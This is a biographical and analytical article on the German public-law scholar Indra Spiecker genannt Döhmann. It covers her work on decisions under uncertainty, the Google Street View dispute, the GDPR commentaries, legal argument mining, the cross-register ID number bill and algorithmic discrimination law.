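# Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann: Career and Work of a German Scholar of Public Law and Information Law

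## Legal training in Germany and the United States, and research at the Max Planck Institute, 1990–2008

Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann (born 1970) is a German professor of public law who works on data protection, information law and the regulation of digital technology. She has headed the Chair for the Law of Digitisation at the University of Cologne since 2024, after chairs in Karlsruhe and Frankfurt. She is best known as a co-editor of two large commentaries on European data protection law, one in German and one in English. A commentary, in German legal usage, is a reference work that explains a statute article by article, and courts and practising lawyers consult it. According to the University of Cologne's profile, *Prof. Dr. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, LL.M. (Georgetown Univ.)*, she also advises governments, companies and NGOs and represents clients before the Federal Constitutional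 Court. Universities and publishers usually shorten *genannt* ("called") in her surname to *gen.*

Public law, chiefly constitutional and administrative law, governs the state and its dealings with citizens. Information law determines who may collect, hold, use and see information, so it covers both data protection and access to public records. The main European statute in the field is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data across the EU since May 2018.

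### The route to a German law chair

German law students finish university with the first state examination. They then complete about two years of practical training, the *Referendariat*, in courts, public authorities and law firms, and take the second state examination, which qualifies them to become judges or attorneys. A professorship also requires a doctorate and, as a rule, a habilitation, usually with a second major thesis. The faculty that accepts the habilitation grants the *venia legendi*, the right to teach certain subjects. Candidates then apply for professorships, whose highest salary grade is W3. In the meantime, they often fill a vacant chair for a semester.

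The order of the steps varies a little. Christoph Engel, the director under whom Spiecker worked in Bonn, passed his state examinations in 1981 and 1987, took his doctorate in 1988 and completed his habilitation in 1992, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. Goldhammer, a younger public lawyer, took his doctorate in 2011, before his second state examination in 2012, and completed his habilitation in 2018, according to his *Die Prognoseentscheidung im Öffentlichen Recht*. Both men took eleven years from the first state examination to the habilitation. Spiecker took thirteen, during which she also earned an American degree and, from 2002, worked part-time.

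### Bonn, Mainz and Washington

Her own CV is the main record for these years. There are two versions, the Universität zu Köln's *Curriculum Vitae*, in German, and the Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's older *Curriculum Vitae*, in English. She studied law in Bonn and Mainz from 1990 to 1994, along with languages and political science until 1993, and passed the first state examination in Rhineland-Palatinate. After a year as a research assistant in Bonn, she went to Georgetown University in Washington, where she completed a Master of Laws (LL.M.) with distinction in 1996. A Fulbright grant and a European Recovery Program (Marshall Plan) scholarship from the Studienstiftung, the German national scholarship foundation, paid for the degree. She stayed in Washington in 1996 as a consultant at Core International. Her CV is the only source for the scholarships, the distinction and the consulting job.

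Back in Germany, she wrote her doctoral thesis in 1996 and 1997 under M. Heinze in Bonn, again with funding from the Studienstiftung. The university awarded the degree in 2000, and the thesis was published as a 212-page book in 2002. Within one country, a final judgment routinely prevents courts from trying the same matter again, under the rule of *ne bis in idem* ("not twice in the same matter"). Spiecker examined the legal force of foreign judgments, including whether they also bar a second trial. The topic belongs to procedural law, which is fairly distant from the field she later became known for, but it already required her to compare legal systems.

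She did her practical training at the Koblenz court of appeal from 1997 to 1999. By her own account, she spent part of it at the law firm Bruckhaus Freshfields Deringer in Düsseldorf, where she also worked freelance. She passed the second state examination in 1999.

### The Max Planck Institute and Osnabrück

The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, in Bonn, studies goods that many people share and that individuals, left to themselves, tend to neglect or overuse, such as a clean environment. Engel, Englerth and colleagues explain in *Recht und Verhalten* (2007), which Spiecker co-edited, that the institute's researchers try to understand such problems and develop solutions, and that this work led its lawyers to study behaviour early on.

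Sources differ on when she was at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. The institute's page, *Prof. Dr. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, LL. M. (Georgetown Univ.)*, lists her as a member from December 1999 to December 2008. Her CV gives 2000 to 2007, and *Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann*, a profile from Normative Orders, the Frankfurt research centre where she was a principal investigator, gives 2000 to 2008. The English CV also lists work for the University of Bonn and the institute between 1997 and 1999. She already held her chair in Karlsruhe by December 2008, so the institute's later end date may mean that her membership continued after her job there ended.

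From 2001 to 2007 she also taught American law and information law at the University of Osnabrück. Her English CV gives this post as "Assistant Professor", but the German title is *Lehrbeauftragte*, a lecturer on a teaching contract, as the editors' notes in *Recht und Verhalten* confirm. Her work from this period, as listed by the Universität zu Köln, covers both subjects and includes a comparison of American and German chemicals law (2003) and a study of how the state gathers information when several levels of government share the work (2005). She also wrote up nine decisions, two of them American, for a casebook on international law.

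A Max Planck institute cannot grant a habilitation, so its researchers must obtain one from a university. The institute had links to Osnabrück. By 2007 Engel was an honorary professor there, and Jörn Lüdemann, another of the institute's lawyers and a co-editor of *Recht und Verhalten*, also taught there. Spiecker completed her habilitation at Osnabrück in the summer semester of 2007, with the right to teach public law, legal theory and foreign public law. She served as an interim professor in Freiburg (winter 2006/07), Konstanz (winter 2007/08) and Karlsruhe, where she became a professor in 2008.

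### State decisions under uncertainty

Spiecker gen. Döhmann's habilitation thesis, *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit* ("State Decisions under Uncertainty"), concerns decisions that authorities must make without knowing all the relevant facts. In the textbook case, an authority establishes the facts and applies a statute to them, and a court can later check both steps. But an authority that must decide whether to allow the release of a genetically modified plant may not know what the plant will do to its surroundings, and may be unable to find out in time. According to the publisher's summary, lawyers tend to treat this situation as an exception to deciding under certainty, although it is becoming more and more common, and have done little research on its legal conditions.

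The last claim is somewhat overstated. The same book series already included Di Fabio's *Risikoentscheidungen im Rechtsstaat* (1994), which uses the monitoring of medicines as its main example, and Stoll's *Sicherheit als Aufgabe von Staat und Gesellschaft* (2003), on environmental and technology law. Spiecker adds to these works by aiming to develop a general doctrine for both legislature and administration, using economics and behavioural research.

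She had tried combining law and economics in two articles. The first, published in 2001 in a volume on the regulation of non-human genetic engineering, sets out legal and economic requirements for state decisions under uncertainty. The second analyses economic models of decision-making and their place in public law, and was written for the 2004 proceedings of a conference of junior public lawyers on law and economics.

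According to the German description of *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit*, her doctrine starts with the procedure that leads up to a decision, specifically how the authority looks for information and when it may stop. The standard economic answer to the second question is to continue as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the expense and delay of further inquiry. An authority can seldom calculate this, because it would have to put a value on findings it does not yet have. Still, under this rule, ending the search is a choice that officials have to justify. Spiecker pursued the practical side in a 2008 volume, edited with Peter Collin, on how the state produces and passes on knowledge. Her own chapter covers the authority's duty to investigate the facts itself and how far it may call on citizens for information.

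To deal with the ignorance that remains however long one searches for information, Spiecker introduces what she calls *Unsicherheitsregeln* (uncertainty rules), which tell legislators and officials whether to count missing knowledge as a risk or as a chance. The precautionary principle in environmental law is a rule of this kind. *Klimawandel, Unsicherheit und Vorsorge*, an article on climate law, describes precaution in the face of climate change as requiring action under uncertainty to prevent serious and irreversible harm, so missing knowledge counts as a risk. A rule that favoured permitting an activity until somebody had shown harm would count the same ignorance as a chance. In 2008, Spiecker reviewed Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, a well-known attack on the precautionary principle, under a title that translates as "Beware of the precautionary principle".

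When nobody knows the facts, a court cannot check whether the authority got them right, but it can check whether the authority searched properly and applied the right uncertainty rule. Spiecker also gives more weight to proportionality, the test by which German courts ask whether a measure suits its purpose, whether a milder one would do as well, and whether the burden on citizens is excessive. Under uncertainty, each of these answers is a forecast. Schneider also addresses decisions under uncertainty in a recent expert statement to the German parliament, describing rationality in such cases as a reflective way of handling ignorance and looking to procedures through which institutions can learn.

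Behavioural research is relevant because neither the people who make decisions nor those affected by them process information perfectly. Much economic theory assumes a *homo oeconomicus* who pursues his own benefit with complete rationality. In his introduction to *Recht und Verhalten*, Lüdemann defends this model as a fruitful tool but denies that it explains all behaviour, and argues that lawyers should adjust it to the context or supplement it with psychology. How people actually read information matters a good deal when a statute relies on them to use it well.

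### How to present the risks of vaccination

Spiecker's own chapter in that book, written with the psychologist Stephanie Kurzenhäuser, applies this to a single statute, the Infection Protection Act, which in 2001 replaced a German epidemics law more than forty years old. The act's drafters relied on voluntary decisions. The state would collect better data, including data on vaccine injuries, and citizens would weigh them and choose. In the preprint of the chapter, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Das juristische Darstellungsgebot*, object that the legislature overlooked how the data are presented. Presentation can influence a decision at least as strongly as the collection of the data, and people misread statistical forecasts especially easily.

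They propose that the statute require institutions that inform the public about vaccine injuries to meet a minimum standard of presentation, such as giving natural frequencies (counts of people in a concrete group) instead of probabilities for a single case. Suppose, for example, that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of them but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Few readers can tell from these percentages how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. In natural frequencies, ten of 1,000 people are ill, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So nine of about 98 positive results are correct, or roughly 9%.

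*Anerkannte Impfschäden in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1990–1999*, a survey of the offices that handle compensation claims for vaccine injuries, counts 389 successful applications out of 2,543 between 1991 and 1999. About 15% of applications therefore succeeded, but this is not the risk of injury from vaccination, because the calculation does not include the number of people vaccinated. According to the survey, such data cannot answer epidemiological or causal questions.

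The legal argument rests on proportionality. The legislature could make vaccination compulsory, but a duty of presentation is far less intrusive and leaves the choice to the citizen. The duty also helps to justify collecting the data, a point that already takes Spiecker gen. Döhmann's work on uncertainty into data protection law. Collecting data on people interferes with their rights. The state can justify this interference only if it serves its purpose, and the justification weakens if the public misunderstands the results. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Kurzenhäuser argue that a suitable form of presentation would justify the interference.

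The weak point is the assumption that better understanding will change behaviour. The Act is meant to raise vaccination rates, but a parent who reads the figures correctly may still decline. If clearer figures do not raise the rates, this milder measure is no real substitute for compulsion. Two other contributors to *Recht und Verhalten* raise related doubts about the whole approach. Engel warns that lawyers cannot necessarily answer their questions with experimental data. Markus Englerth argues that findings about irrational behaviour cannot by themselves justify paternalism. That objection has less force here, since the duty would bind institutions and leave patients free.

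The practical complaint was still being made during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a statement on the science news service idw, a German network for evidence-based medicine criticised the lack of fact boxes showing the benefits and harms of the vaccines in absolute frequencies. It said the official recommendations were detailed, but lay readers could hardly follow them. A health-research institute eventually published such a comparison on its own initiative.

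### The unpublished thesis

Spiecker completed her habilitation in 2007, but publication of the thesis has been delayed repeatedly. The University of Cologne's *List of Publications* dates it to 2023, and the German list to 2024. The publisher, Mohr Siebeck, then announced *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit*, at about 600 pages, for January 2025 and later for September 2025. One bookseller's author note still places Spiecker at the University of Karlsruhe, which suggests that the book was first announced while she was there.

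Booksellers' listings for Spiecker gen. Döhmann's *Staatliche Entscheidungen unter Unsicherheit* conflict, and none confirms that the book has appeared. A Munich law bookshop lists it as no longer available and a British shop as sold out, while a Romanian shop lists it among books still in publication. Shops often take such entries from a publisher's advance notices, so a book marked "sold out" may never have been on sale.

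## Professor in Karlsruhe and Frankfurt: data protection law, 2008–2024

### A law chair among computer scientists

Spiecker came to Karlsruhe in late 2008, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2005–2009* (2010), the activity report of the university's Zentrum für Angewandte Rechtswissenschaft. She took the centre's third chair, the only one in public law, after Jürgen Kühling had left for Regensburg. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and Federal Court of Justice both sit in Karlsruhe, but the city's university has no law faculty. Klaus Kinkel, a former foreign minister, wanted to give it one in the 1990s. The plan failed, and in 1999 the university founded the smaller centre, with three professorships, in the faculty of computer science.

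Few of the students she taught there were future lawyers. The centre taught the law courses, a fifth of the curriculum, in a degree that combined computer science, economics and law. It also taught students of subjects from mathematics to journalism. Spiecker was managing director of its research arm, the Institute for Information and Economic Law, where Thomas Dreier, the centre's founding director, worked on copyright and Peter Sester on commercial law. She covered data protection, trade secrets, telecommunications, environmental law and social law.

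The activity report also shows how her habilitation on uncertainty led her to data protection. In her research programme, she studied how the state obtains knowledge, how it passes knowledge on to experts and citizens, and what limits the law, including data protection law, sets to both.

In March 2011 the federal research ministry launched three cybersecurity centres, including KASTEL in Karlsruhe. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, KASTEL brought together several chairs of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (the university's name since a 2009 merger), a Fraunhofer institute for image analysis and other regional partners to develop secure software. Spiecker's CV lists her as a director of KASTEL since 2011, while another Goethe University page lists her as a member. Her group there studied how people can validly consent to data processing online, when "intelligent" video surveillance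 is lawful, and how to anonymise data effectively.

Intelligent surveillance software searches camera images for particular people or events. It can follow one person from camera to camera, but it can also hide the footage from operators until something happens. The title of an article she co-wrote in 2012 asks whether the technology is a nightmare or a gain for data protection. In 2014 she published another on how to use it lawfully in public spaces. She also worked with engineers and economists on an assessment of service robots (2011), and with Dreier on their legal aspects (2012). In 2023 she co-wrote an article on liability and data protection when shops use robots.

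### Was Google Street View lawful?

The best-known case of her Karlsruhe years concerned Google's plan to publish panoramic street pictures of German cities, taken by cars with cameras on their roofs. Dreier and Spiecker wrote an expert opinion on the service for the government of Rhineland-Palatinate, as the civil rights organisation Humanistische Union reported in *Google II* (2010). They also published a 138-page book on the subject in 2010.

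Data protection law applies only to personal data, so the first question is whether a picture of a house contains information about an identifiable person. If it does, the German law of the time prohibited processing it unless a statute allowed it. Two provisions of the old Federal Data Protection Act might have allowed it, according to a paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, a state parliament. Both permitted the use of data from generally accessible sources, which according to the paper included street views because anyone can see them from the road. Neither provision applied if the resident's interest in being left out clearly outweighed the company's interest in the data. A Bundestag document on a later bill describes this case-by-case weighing as the way the Act protected the constitutional right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how their own data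 is used.

In a talk on 29 June 2010, Spiecker raised objections that each bear on a different step of this test. She argued that a detached house is easy to link to its owner and that its picture lets anyone draw conclusions about the owner's social and economic position with a click, which makes the picture personal data. She also objected to the height of the cameras, which gave views into private areas that an ordinary passer-by does not have. If she was right, the argument from general accessibility fails for those pictures, because the public could not see what they show. Google blurred faces and number plates, but she considered this insufficient because the company kept the raw pictures without any anonymisation, so better blurring of the published images could not meet her objection.

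Google's interest in offering the service, the public's interest in using it, and the fact that house fronts face the street counted on the other side. In February 2010, Nikolaus Forgó's institute for legal informatics in Hannover had presented an opinion at a Google event in Berlin. According to idw, the institute saw no decisive data protection objections. It thus disagreed about the same statute with the specialists who wrote for a state government. This is not very surprising, because a test of whether one interest "clearly" outweighs another leaves a lot to the judgment of the person applying it.

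The Humanistische Union reported Spiecker's objections but not whether the study judged the service as a whole to be unlawful. Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg proposed a change to the Federal Data Protection Act. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, adopted their proposal as a bill on 9 July 2010, according to the Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. By September, several hundred thousand people had asked Google to leave their home or business out of Street View, according to the news report *Strong German opposition to Google Street View* (2010), which cites *Der Spiegel*.

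Google published pictures of 20 large cities later that year. When a woman sued over images of her home, a Berlin court ruled for the company, according to Search Engine Land's *German Court OKs Google Street View Imagery In "Landmark Decision"*. According to the state data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2013), Google's cars returned to German roads in March 2011, but the company said they were, for the time being, collecting street names and shop locations for its maps, not pictures for Street View. Spiecker returned to the question under the GDPR in 2022, in a volume of essays in honour of Dreier. The GDPR still requires weighing the company's legitimate interests against those of the people affected, so the earlier arguments remain relevant.

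### Frankfurt and the legacy of Spiros Simitis

Spiecker moved to Goethe University Frankfurt in 2013, to a chair for public law, information law, environmental law and administrative science. (One page on the university's site lists legal theory instead of administrative science.) IxTheo's library authority record, *Spiecker genannt Döhmann, Indra 1970-*, confirms the dates of both the Karlsruhe and the Frankfurt post. Her CV at the Universität zu Köln is the only source for the offers she turned down. It lists four, from 2012, 2013 and 2019: a chair for network industries in Mannheim, one for environmental and technology law in Trier, one for law and computer science at the Technical University of Berlin, and one for IT and data protection law in Hannover, at the same institute that had defended Street View in 2010.

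In Frankfurt she became managing director of the Research Centre for Data Protection, which Spiros Simitis had previously directed. Simitis (1934–2023), a Greek-German lawyer, wrote the state of Hesse's 1970 data protection act, widely regarded as the first in the world. He had been a professor in Frankfurt since 1969 and was Hesse's data protection commissioner from 1975 to 1991. In 1977 he refused the new post of federal commissioner because the government had cut the planned staff from 32 to 20. His commentary on the Federal Data Protection Act first appeared in 1978 and reached its seventh edition in 2011.

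Spiecker continued this work partly with Simitis. From 2014 they edited a book series on data protection law, which Goethe University Frankfurt still lists under both names, and in 2015 they wrote a blog article on the German plans to make telecoms companies store connection data. The 2019 commentary also carries both their names. Simitis was trained in private law and also held a chair in labour law, while Spiecker is a public lawyer, and her own writing from these years deals largely with authorities and procedures. In a 2014 essay she treats the right to be forgotten as a remedy for weak enforcement, and in a 2016 essay she argues that data protection authorities must be independent to be effective. Simitis's quarrel over staff in 1977 had been about much the same problem, since a law does little if its supervisory office is understaffed.

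She was also a director of Ineges, the university's institute for European health policy and social law, and its managing director from 2020 to 2023. Health law and data protection law overlap because health data is among the most sensitive kinds of data and researchers want a lot of it. With her colleague A. Wallrabenstein she edited a volume on health care under the GDPR (2019). In 2022 she and W. Fröhlich criticised "broad consent", by which patients agree in advance to the use of their data in medical studies not yet designed. The title of their article describes the version used by a German network for medical data as the wrong path. She also joined a team that planned a randomised trial of webcams that let parents at home see their babies in neonatal intensive care units.

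### The two commentaries

The GDPR's 99 articles leave many questions open, partly because many of them use words like "appropriate" or "legitimate" that need interpretation. In a major commentary, a named specialist explains where each article's wording came from, what its terms mean, how courts and authorities have applied it and where scholars disagree, and usually takes a side. The commentary has no legal force, but judges may cite it, and it may contain the only detailed interpretation of a point the courts have not yet decided.

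The German commentary, which Spiecker edited with Simitis and Gerrit Hornung, appeared in 2019 and has 1,474 pages. It succeeds Simitis's earlier commentary and covers both the GDPR and the new Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates what the GDPR leaves to Germany. Her publication list at the Universität zu Köln gives a second edition as forthcoming in 2024. The English commentary, which she edited with Vagelis Papakonstantinou, Hornung and Paul de Hert, appeared in 2023 and has 1,211 pages.

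Her Frankfurt university page describes the German book as the leading commentary, though her publication list mentions reviews of several of her other books but none of either commentary. The University of Cologne describes the other book as the first major commentary on the GDPR in English. That is hard to accept, since Oxford University Press had published one, edited by Christopher Kuner, Lee Bygrave and Christopher Docksey, in 2020.

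Spiecker wrote on Article 1 in both works, together with Hornung. The article gives the GDPR two aims: to protect people when others process their data, and to let personal data move freely within the EU. Member states may not restrict this movement for reasons of data protection. The second aim matters in practice when a member state wants stricter rules for some kind of data than the GDPR contains. Such rules would serve the first aim but may hinder the common market, so the state needs a clause in the GDPR that allows them. A commentator on Article 1 has to explain how far each aim reaches when they conflict, and this affects how one reads the other 98 articles.

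She wrote alone on Articles 63 onwards, which deal with disagreements between national authorities. EU law requires these authorities to be independent, so nobody may give them orders, but somebody still has to decide when two of them interpret the same law differently. In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken the independence requirement by placing some of its authorities under the supervision of state governments. Spiecker published a note on the judgment.

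If a company has its European headquarters in Dublin and customers in every member state, the Irish authority leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned". Article 4(24) of the GDPR defines this term, and Spiecker and Hornung also wrote on that provision in the English commentary. The objecting authority must show what risk the draft poses to people's rights or, where it applies, to the free flow of data. If the Irish authority does not accept the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the authorities sit together. The Board has one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The Irish authority must then base its final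 decision on the Board's. In urgent cases, Article 66 lets another authority act at once on its own territory, for three months at most.

The procedure keeps each authority independent of governments but subject to its peers. It leaves commentators to work out how detailed an objection must be, and whether the Board may settle only the points in dispute or review the whole case. The answers determine how much power the lead authority has over companies that serve the whole continent.

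### Teaching a computer to recognise legal arguments

In Frankfurt, Spiecker continued to work with computer scientists. Besides giving legal opinions on their systems, she co-wrote technical papers, including one on how to warn website owners about privacy problems (2021) and one on how police authorities could compare data without disclosing it to each other (2022). The most substantial is *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal, Faber and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2023. Three of its seven authors, including Spiecker, came from Frankfurt's law faculty.

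Argument mining is the automatic search for arguments in texts. Earlier programs mostly sorted sentences into premises and conclusions, which is of limited help to lawyers, who want to know what kind of argument a court has used. Habernal and colleagues therefore drew on legal theory to distinguish sixteen types of argument, including interpretation by wording or by purpose, the separate steps of the proportionality test, and "distinguishing", where a court explains why an earlier case does not apply. They also recorded who made each argument, such as the applicant, the state or the court.

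Six law students spent a year marking up judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, mainly on the right to private and family life. Two postdoctoral researchers supervised them, and two law professors advised. The students' agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was in the 0.70s in the first round and mostly above 0.80 after the team clarified the instructions. The finished collection has 373 decisions and 15,205 marked passages. Of these passages, 57% apply the law to the facts of the case, only two overrule an earlier decision, and none interprets the Convention by its history.

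The researchers then trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, on about 1.4 gigabytes of European legal texts and trained it to label every word of a paragraph. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. Their version runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare and common labels equally.

| Model | Type of argument | Who made it |
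|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 37.4 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large with extra legal training | 43.1 | 91.4 |

The extra training helped with the harder task and made little difference to the easier one. The low score of 43 is an average of widely different results. The model scored about 82 for words in passages that apply the law to the facts, 85 for those that cite precedents, and zero on several types for which it had hardly any examples. When the lawyers on the team reread its errors, they sometimes found the model's answer more convincing than the official one, judging only by the single paragraph it had been given, whereas the students had known the rest of the judgment.

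A more serious weakness appeared when the team tested the model on 20 cases about the prohibition of torture. The score for argument types fell to 31.5, and the model recognised almost no proportionality arguments, which are rare in such cases. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to family-life judgments. Predicting a case's importance from its arguments worked only slightly better than guessing. Habernal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

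All these results predate current language models, which can read a whole judgment at once, so they don't show what AI can do with legal texts today. The collection of marked judgments is still useful, however. *LAR-ECHR* (2024) describes a newer test built from it, in which a model has to choose the next statement in a court's reasoning from several candidates.

### Journals and book series

Her publication list also gives her editorships, most of which she shares with others.

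| Years | Journal or series | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | Book series of the Karlsruhe law centre | Editor, with Dreier |
| 2012–2013 | *Karlsruher Dialog zum Informationsrecht* (lecture series) | Editor |
| since 2014 | *Frankfurter Studien zum Datenschutz* | Editor, with Simitis |
| since 2014 | *Computer und Recht* | Co-editor and joint editor-in-chief |
| since 2015 | *Verwaltungsarchiv* (administrative law) | Co-editor |
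| since 2015 | *European Data Protection Law Review* | Founding co-editor |
| since 2018 | *Dokumentation zum Datenschutz* (collected documents) | Co-editor |
| since 2020 | *Frankfurter Studien zum Umweltrecht* (environmental law) | Co-editor |
| since 2020 | *Zeitschrift für Datenschutzrecht* | Co-editor |
| since 2020 | *PinG* (data protection) | Co-editor |
| since 2020 | *Schriften zum IT-Sicherheitsrecht* (IT security law) | Co-editor |
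| since 2023 | *AI Regulation and Law* | Founding co-editor |

The last journal is listed as *AI Regulation and Law* in the publication list but as *Artificial Intelligence Law Review* in her University of Cologne profile, so its title is uncertain.

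## Adviser to government, academies and courts

Ministries, agencies and foundations can commission legal opinions (*Rechtsgutachten*) from German law professors on questions of their choosing. The federal government appoints professors to expert commissions, and committees of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, invite them to hearings and collect written statements beforehand. The national academies include them in working groups that publish policy advice. A law professor may also represent a party before the Federal Constitutional Court in place of an attorney. Professors' advice is not binding, and since clients choose whom to ask, it helps to know who commissioned or published an opinion.

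### One number for more than fifty registers

German authorities keep data on citizens in many separate registers. In 2020 the federal government proposed to link these through the tax identification number, which until then had served only for tax. About 56 bodies that keep registers were to add the number to their records within five years. Citizens would no longer have to give every office the same details, and the government argued in a Bundestag document that digital administration must rule out mix-ups between people.

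The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal party FDP, published a 46-page analysis of the bill in December 2020. Spiecker wrote it with Christoph Sorge, who holds a chair in legal informatics in Saarbrücken, and Jörn von Lucke, who works on administrative informatics in Friedrichshafen. All three wanted the bill stopped. The analysis is attached to Sorge's statement to parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung und Verwendung einer Identifikationsnummer* (2020).

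Their main objection is that a number stored in every register lets anyone with access combine a person's records into a profile. As a safeguard, the bill had intermediaries pass requests between authorities in a kind of double envelope, so that they could see who was asking whom but not read the contents. A "data cockpit" would also show citizens the transfers afterwards. But two authorities that both hold the tax number can match their records directly, without the intermediary. Employers and banks know the number too, and every further database containing it is another target for hackers.

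The main constitutional question is proportionality. Spiecker and her co-authors accept that the bill has a legitimate aim, though not an especially weighty one. They argue that a general number is unnecessary because separate numbers for each area of administration would achieve the same aim with less risk. Even if a general number were necessary, they consider the burden excessive, because the bill covers practically everybody, more registers could join later, and private bodies are not forbidden to use the number.

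Under their alternatives, a person has one number for tax, another for residents' registration, and so on. If the registration office needs something from the tax office, it sends its own number for that person to the intermediary, which replaces it with the tax number and forwards the request. The reply goes back the same way. They describe two versions:

- In the root-number model, based on Austria's system, a secret number exists for each person. A cryptographic hash function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse, derives a different number from it for each area. These numbers have to be very long.
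- In the "NEU-ID" model, each area keeps its existing numbers or receives random new ones. They can be short enough for people to handle, but the intermediary must store tables showing which numbers belong together. It does not need names or addresses.

The government had rejected the Austrian system as too complex, slow and expensive. Sorge replies that the bill offers no evidence for this, and that the extra work would fall mainly on intermediaries that the bill creates anyway. A hacker who broke into an intermediary could still link the numbers, but under the government's plan the records could be linked without a break-in. The analysis recommends reducing the risk with independent intermediaries, perhaps run by the data protection authorities, and hardware that blocks any translation without a legal basis.

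Other lawyers disagreed on the constitutional point. According to the Humanistische Union's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Identifikationsnummer*, a 2017 study from the University of Speyer found a cross-register number lawful, and the Federal Fiscal Court had upheld the tax number. The Speyer study directly contradicts Spiecker and her co-authors. The court's decision is weaker evidence against them, because it concerned a number used only for tax, which is roughly what they want for every area.

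The Bundestag's interior committee held a hearing on 14 December 2020. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 114. Sitzung* (2020) lists Sorge among the experts but not Spiecker, so her arguments reached the committee through his statement. Another expert, Bock, also argued in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung und Verwendung einer Identifikationsnummer* that less intrusive alternatives existed. Parliament nevertheless passed the act in 2021 and kept the tax number. The analysis had predicted that the law would very probably fail before the Constitutional Court and that the project would have to start again within months. In September 2022, however, the project's coordinating office, Gesamtsteuerung Registermodernisierung (2022), was explaining the legal basis to municipalities and preparing them for the work.

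### Discrimination by algorithm

In December 2018 Spiecker and Wiebke Fröhlich published "Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?" ("Can algorithms discriminate?") on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website. Spiecker later cited the post for the point that a system built on distorted data perpetuates discrimination. A program that learns from a company's past hiring, for example, also learns the preferences of the people who did the hiring. Fröhlich's later book on the subject, *Diskriminierungsrisiken algorithmischer Entscheidungsprozesse* (2024), appeared in the data protection series that Spiecker edits.

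Spiecker was a member of the expert commission for the federal government's Third Gender Equality Report from 2019 to 2021. The government had asked the commission how to shape digitalisation so that it serves equality between women and men. Tschech (2021) describes in *Algorithmische Diskriminierung* how the commission looked closely at algorithmic systems in employment. The commission concluded that employers who use such systems should have to prove that the systems do not discriminate.

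Two years later, Spiecker and the law professor Emanuel Towfigh applied this idea beyond employment. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency had asked them whether the General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 protects people from discrimination by algorithmic decision systems, and how to close any gaps. The Act forbids employers and many businesses to disadvantage people because of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity. It applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. *Coded Bias* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, 2023) concludes that the Act nevertheless protects people poorly, mainly because they can hardly ever prove their case.

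A program can discriminate without data on sex or origin if it uses a proxy, an apparently neutral feature that correlates with one of them. A postcode can be a proxy for origin where many migrants live in one district. If a company's software prefers applicants who have never interrupted their careers, it puts women at a disadvantage, because pregnancy and maternity leave lead them to interrupt their careers more often than men.

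Section 22 of the Act is meant to help a woman in this position. She only has to present indications of discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. A human employer might provide such an indication by addressing a job advertisement to men, but when software is used, all she has is a rejection. She may not know that a program was involved, let alone which data it used. She also bears the full burden of proving that the company treated her differently from others, and she has two months to make her claim. Compensation is usually low and a lawsuit expensive, so doing nothing is often rational. If a system excludes a whole group in advance, there may be no identifiable victim who could sue.

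Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh therefore recommend that proof of the software's use be enough to shift the burden to the company. The company chose the system and can document how it works, and the rule would give it a reason to buy only systems it can explain. A claimant would still have to find out about the software, so the two scholars also favour a duty to disclose it. They cite the Gender Equality Report, but Spiecker gen. Döhmann co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. An article by the legal scholar Grünberger, whose proposal they follow, is better evidence that others share the view.

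Under this strict rule, an applicant would no longer need to show any sign that sex or origin had played a part, and even a company with a fair system would have to prove that it had not discriminated. Spiecker and Towfigh discuss a milder version, in which a company could meet its burden of proof with an independent certificate unless the claimant rebutted it. They are wary of this because nobody has settled yet what such a certificate would require.

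They also want the Act to cover the developers of these systems, and to add "relationships" to the list of protected characteristics. Their example is an American program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which took into account crimes and drug use among a person's family, friends and neighbours. They argue that the new characteristic would preserve the Act's closed list while covering the many correlations such systems find. But a characteristic broad enough to cover almost any statistical link between people would, in practice, make the list open-ended.

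The Anti-Discrimination Agency can inform people and seek a settlement but cannot go to court. Spiecker and Towfigh's most contested proposal would give it rights to information and investigation, a conciliation body and its own right to sue. Critics object that the state would be taking sides in a private dispute by putting its lawyers and money behind one party, while victims of other civil wrongs get no such help. Existing collective actions in German law are open to associations but not to authorities. Spiecker and Towfigh reply that those actions exist because individuals cannot enforce the law alone, for instance in environmental and consumer law, and that the same is true of discrimination. They add that the Agency is fairly independent and that EU law requires effective enforcement. They concede that the change would be a major step for the legal system and that the Agency would need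 far more resources.

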